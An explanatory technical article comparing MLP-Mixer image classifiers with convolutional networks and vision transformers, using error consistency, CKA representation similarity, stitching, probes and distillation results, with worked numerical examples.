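Two models with 80% accuracy agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. On 100 images, each model makes 20 errors, and they share 10 of them, compared with 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

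Raw agreement can be misleading for accurate models. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy agree on 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one. Kappa corrects for this and is slightly negative (−0.05) in that case, but it cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. Its maximum is 0.55 for models with 80% and 60% accuracy, so kappa would understate how similar the errors of a weak Mixer and a strong transformer are.

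Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study compared 52 models with 90 people, who made 85,120 judgements, on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and several kinds of noise. People and models saw exactly the same images, so their errors can be compared image by image. Most models made similar errors to one another, whether or not they were trained with labels, while people failed on different images. The five vision transformers had more shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. The best transformer, a ViT-L trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. Larger training sets often made a model's errors more like people's.

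The 52 models include no Mixer, but if networks trained in such different ways make similar errors, a Mixer probably makes many of them too.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also reports that transformers have more shape bias than convolutional networks and that their errors are largely more consistent with human errors. Augmentation raised the shape bias of a ResNet and a ViT by about the same amount, but it lowered the ResNet's ImageNet accuracy more.

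In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), kappa between people and convolutional networks on cue-conflict images rose with the networks' shape bias, from 0.066 at a bias of 20.5% to 0.098 at 34.7% and 0.195 at 81.4%. If Mixers followed the same trend, a shape bias of 35% to 39% would give them a kappa of about 0.1, so their errors would overlap with people's only slightly more than chance predicts.

Comparing a Mixer's errors with those of other networks is more relevant and needs no human data. The ImageNet-only versions of Mixer-B/16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have nearly equal accuracies, so chance agreement between any two is about 64% and differences in accuracy hardly limit kappa. Running all three on the same validation images would show whether the Mixer's errors are closer to the transformer's or the ResNet's. Two Mixers trained from different random starting weights would provide the baseline,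 since networks with the same architecture and training still differ in some of their errors.

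## Similarity of internal representations

Two networks can make the same errors and still process images differently internally. Researchers check this by comparing activations, the numbers a network's layers compute for each image. Two studies have compared Mixers with other architectures using centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most common measure of similarity between activations. In one, Mixers were more similar to vision transformers than to ResNets. In the other, a Mixer was quite different from both a transformer and a convolutional network.

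### How CKA compares two layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether images that have similar representations in a layer of one network also have similar representations in a layer of another. It doesn't match neurons one by one, which wouldn't work because the layers may have different widths and their neurons come in no particular order.

Run m images through both networks and write the activations of the two layers as matrices **X** and **Y**, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Then compute the Gram matrices **K** = **XX**ᵀ and **L** = **YY**ᵀ. Entry (i, j) of a Gram matrix is the dot product of the activations for images i and j, so it is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. Both matrices are m by m, whatever the widths of the layers. Next, centre them by computing **K**′ = **HKH** and **L**′ = **HLH**, where **H** is the identity matrix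 minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/m. This has the same effect as subtracting each neuron's average over the images from its activations. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^2_{ij}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^2_{ij}}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1.

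Take two photographs of cats and one of a car, and two layers with a single neuron each. Layer A has the activations 0, 0 and 3, so it treats the cats alike. Layer B has 0, 3 and 3, so it treats the second cat like the car. After centring, the activations are (−1, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, 1), and the Gram matrices are

$$\mathbf{K}' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \mathbf{L}' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

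The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squares of the entries add up to 36 for each matrix, so the CKA is 9/36 = 0.25.

A layer with three neurons, each responding to only one of the images, treats all three images as equally different, yet its CKA with layer A is 0.71. The plain formula gives scores that are too high when there are few images, so careful studies use a corrected version.

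CKA doesn't change if the neurons are reordered, the activation space is rotated, or every activation is doubled. *RegMean++* (2025) points out that CKA does change under other invertible linear maps. For example, multiplying one neuron's activations by ten changes it.

### Vision transformers and ResNets

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, trained mostly on JFT-300M. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers, using the corrected formula on batches of 1,024 images and counting intermediate outputs, such as those of normalisation steps, as layers.

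Within a vision transformer, all layers had fairly similar representations, even the lowest and highest. ResNet layers fell into stages, with much less similarity between low and high layers. The lowest 60 layers of a ResNet, about half of the network, matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half of the ResNet matched about the next third. The last third of the transformer did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly update the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

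Raghu and colleagues trace these differences to two causes. The first is that even a transformer's lowest layers have access to the whole image, with some attention heads attending mainly to nearby patches and others to all of it. When the researchers split the first block's heads by how far they attend, the most local heads gave features most like those of the low ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased.

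The other cause is the skip connections, which add each step's input to its output. The ratio of the size of the vector on the skip connection to the size of the update added to it was much higher in the transformer than in the ResNet. In transformers trained without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and accuracy dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

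### Where the Mixer falls

Raghu and colleagues report preliminary Mixer results in a short appendix. At every model size they tried, the Mixer's layers fell into two blocks, a small one at the beginning and a larger one after it, with little similarity between them. Overall, they found the Mixers "more similar to ViT than ResNets". The text doesn't name the Mixer variants or their training data, and they show the similarities as heatmaps without quoting any scores. The captions describe the models as vision transformers, which is presumably a copying error.

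The Mixer's two-block pattern differs from the uniform similarity of a transformer. Raghu and colleagues got a split like this in a transformer only by removing skip connections, but a Mixer has skip connections around both steps of every layer. The split may arise because an early layer adds an update much larger than the vector it receives, so that the skip connection has little effect there. The ratio of these two sizes would show whether this happens, but Raghu and colleagues report it only for transformers, not for a Mixer.

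The second study, *One-for-All* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), compared MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network), ViT-S and Mixer-B/16. MobileNetV2's features resembled only those of the shallower layers of the other two, much as Raghu and colleagues had found for ResNets and transformers. Hao and colleagues also describe the features of ViT-S and Mixer-B/16 as "quite different as well".

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a Mixer can be closer to a transformer than to a ResNet and still be far from both. Neither study reports the CKA between two Mixers trained from different random starting weights, which would show how high it gets when the networks differ only by chance. Comparing Mixers with transformers that average their tokens instead of using a class token would also be fairer, since Mixers average theirs. Raghu and colleagues trained such a transformer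 and found that its last layers kept less information about where each token came from. A single token from its last layer was almost as useful for classification as all the tokens.

### What the token-mixing weights look like

The weights give more direct evidence of what a Mixer has learned. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the first token-mixing layers of a Mixer-B/16 trained on JFT-300M and found that some hidden units respond to the whole image and others only to a smaller region. The deeper layers have no clearly identifiable structure.

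The pairs of units with opposite phase, where one unit's weights are roughly the negative of the other's, also occur in convolutional networks, and GELU is a reason for them. For a picture that is blue at the top, a unit with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) might have an input of 2, which GELU passes on almost unchanged, as 1.95. For a picture that is blue at the bottom, the input is −2 and GELU returns only −0.05, so the network needs a second unit with the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) to detect it. The pairs are evidence that the Mixer learned to handle contrasts in both directions, but they are unrelated to locality.

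The units that cover smaller regions are better, though limited, evidence that a Mixer learns locality. Tolstikhin and colleagues don't count these units or measure the regions they cover. They also don't test whether the same filter appears at many positions, which is the other defining property of convolution. They paired each unit with its closest inverse among all the units, which could make the pairing look cleaner than it is.

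The learned structure also depends on training. Models trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21K with heavy augmentation had markedly different token-mixing weights from the JFT-300M model. In the patch embedding, 32-pixel patches led to smooth, low-frequency filters, while most filters for 16-pixel patches had high frequencies and no clear structure. Raghu and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in transformers. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 didn't learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained on ImageNet alone, although the smaller ViT-B/32 did.

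### What CKA can miss

A few high-variance directions can dominate the CKA score. Suppose layers A and B from the example each gain a second neuron with the activations 10, −10 and 0. Their CKA rises from 0.25 to more than 0.999, although their first neurons still respond differently to the second cat. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the norm in the formula, which sums squared singular values. For two nearly identical layers, a direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. A related measure, normalized Bures similarity, doesn't square the values, so the same direction counts only ten times as much.

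The score can also fall when the network's behaviour doesn't change. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose activations on three inputs are (0, 0, 3) and (1, −1, 0), multiplying the second neuron's activations by ten gives a CKA of only 0.34 between the old and new versions of the layer. The network's outputs stay the same if the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by ten.

A few unusual images can have a similar effect. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of activations with a copy in which 2% of the points had been moved. CKA dropped almost to zero as the moved points went further away. Two measures based on nearest neighbours failed in the same way, but measures based only on the order of distances did not.

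CKA also has several versions. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that they differ in the kernel, the estimator and how they express the score, and that they give different values on the same data. The two Mixer studies use different versions. Hao and colleagues give the uncorrected formula and apply it to small batches, which would raise their scores, so the difference they saw between ViT-S and Mixer-B/16 may be larger than their heatmaps show. The results may also not carry over to other images, since *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that how consistent similarity is across datasets depends on the models' training objective.

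### Stitching, probes and distillation

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features after a linear map. It joins the first layers of one frozen network to the last layers of another through a single trainable linear layer, then checks whether the combined network stays accurate. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect the result because the added layer can undo it.

Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 would be easy to stitch because, apart from ViT's class token, both pass 196 tokens with 768 channels from layer to layer. The stitching layer would be one 768 by 768 matrix applied to each token. No stitching result for a Mixer seems to have been published.

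Linear probes measure what information a layer contains by fitting a linear classifier to its activations. Raghu and colleagues fitted probes to each layer of their transformers and ResNets, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Large transformers trained on JFT-300M were up to about 30 points more accurate in their middle layers than the same models trained only on ImageNet. They didn't probe a Mixer. Tolstikhin and colleagues report five-shot accuracies that probe the Mixer's final features, but these don't measure how the features develop from layer to layer.

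Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from a teacher, gives some indirect evidence on Mixers. Hao and colleagues tested FitNet, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate features through a learned projection, and ordinary distillation, which trains it to reproduce the teacher's predictions. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher | Student | Student alone | Teacher's features (FitNet) | Teacher's predictions |
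|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-18 | 69.75 | 70.78 | 70.89 |
| Mixer-B/16 | MobileNetV2 | 68.87 | 71.59 | 71.92 |
| Mixer-B/16 | DeiT-T | 72.17 | 74.38 | 74.16 |
| ResNet-50 | ResMLP-S12 | 76.65 | 78.13 | 77.41 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ResMLP-S12 | 76.65 | 74.69 | 76.84 |
| Swin-T | ResMLP-S12 | 76.65 | 76.48 | 76.67 |

Imitating the Mixer's features helped two convolutional students and a transformer student about as much as imitating its predictions did. MobileNetV2 gained 2.7 points from the features, even though its deeper layers had low CKA with the Mixer's. The ResMLP student gained most from the features of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but lost two points when it imitated those of ConvNeXt-T, which is also convolutional. Hao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's small filters capture local texture that patch-based networks miss.

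These results can't rank the architectures by similarity, because the teachers also differ in accuracy and the students differ in how they were trained. They show, however, that a low CKA doesn't prevent one network from learning from another's features. Imitation can also hurt the student. On CIFAR-100, imitating ConvNeXt-T's features lowered ResMLP-S12's accuracy from 66.6% to 45.5%.

Comparing networks by their predictions does not require choosing layers. Error consistency compares predictions on ordinary images. Adversarial transfer gives related evidence and groups some MLP-based networks with small vision transformers.

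### Do architectures converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data, because they all model the same world. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough and well-trained Mixer should learn much the same representation as a transformer or convolutional network.

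Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, tested eight independently trained models on ImageNet with a local version of CKA that uses only each image's nearest neighbours. The models trained to recognise or describe images were substantially aligned with one another. Untrained copies of the same architectures scored below 0.01, so the alignment came from training. None of the model families named in the paper, which include DINOv2 and the image encoder AIMv2, is MLP-based, so this is weak evidence that alignment doesn't depend on architecture.

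Part of the dispute is about measurement. A rival "Aristotelian" hypothesis relies on a contrast between two trends, one in how far models agree on each image's neighbours and one in CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this contrast can depend on how researchers calibrate the scores. It also proves that two models can put all distances between images in the same order, and so agree on every image's neighbours, and still fail a CKA test. For example, one model might place three pairs of images at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 1, 4 and 9. When the differences between the models are small,

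$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \approx \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(D, \phi(D))\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where D is the matrix of distances in one model, φ the function that stretches them, σ the size of any remaining random disagreement and ς the spread of the distances. Random disagreement a tenth as large as the spread lowers CKA by only 0.005, whereas the stretching counts in full. A low CKA between a Mixer and a transformer is therefore compatible with both networks grouping images in the same way.

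Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, ask whether networks that end with similar representations also get there by similar steps. For each image, they find the nearest neighbour in layer A and its rank among the image's neighbours in layer B. Their measure, information imbalance, is the average of these ranks over all images, divided by half the number of images. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2. A value near 0 means layer A predicts layer B's neighbours, and 1 means it does no better than chance. Swapping the layers can change the value, so the measure can show that one layer contains information the other lacks.

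Mahaut and Baroni compared two supervised classifiers, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, with DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel. Layers at the same relative depth were generally the most similar, except in iGPT, whose layers were all much alike. The transformers' representations changed smoothly from layer to layer, while ConvNeXt's jumped back and forth. For instance, the information imbalance between ConvNeXt's middle layer and layer 5 was about 0.2, rising to 0.3 at layer 6 and falling below 0.2 at layer 7. They suggest that the locality of convolution may be responsible. But a ConvNeXt trained with the objective of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, was markedly smoother, so training explains part of the difference.

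The training objective also determined which information the networks discarded. In the early layers of all four, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a low-level property with it, such as colour warmth or edge density, compared with 15% by chance. This share dropped in the late layers of both supervised classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, but stayed high in DINOv2. The study did not include a Mixer. A Mixer trained on labels would probably discard this information too, but its representations are unlikely to change as smoothly from layer to layer as a transformer's, given the two blocks that Raghu and colleagues saw.

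*Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, July 2026) isolates token mixing more closely by comparing VMamba-T and MambaOut-T, which have nearly equal ImageNet accuracies (81.3% and 81.5%). VMamba-T is a state-space model that mixes tokens by scanning the image in four directions, with weights that depend on the image's content, while MambaOut-T uses convolutions. CKA was high between the two models' early stages, but VMamba's final blocks resembled neither MambaOut's nor its own earlier blocks.

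Yu and Park then looked for the class information in the final tokens. They rescaled every token to the same length, which leaves only its direction, and classified the image from one token at a time. The average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut, so MambaOut depends more on the tokens' lengths. It also did so in image segmentation, which labels every pixel. After full training on this task, VMamba scored 47.9 and MambaOut 47.1 on the ADE20K benchmark. With all tokens rescaled to the same length, the scores were 47.5 and 41.5.

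Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore store evidence differently. It is less clear whether token mixing causes this difference. In VMamba, the tokens with the largest norms tend to lie in the background, and this pattern remained when Yu and Park removed the scanning step and retrained the network.
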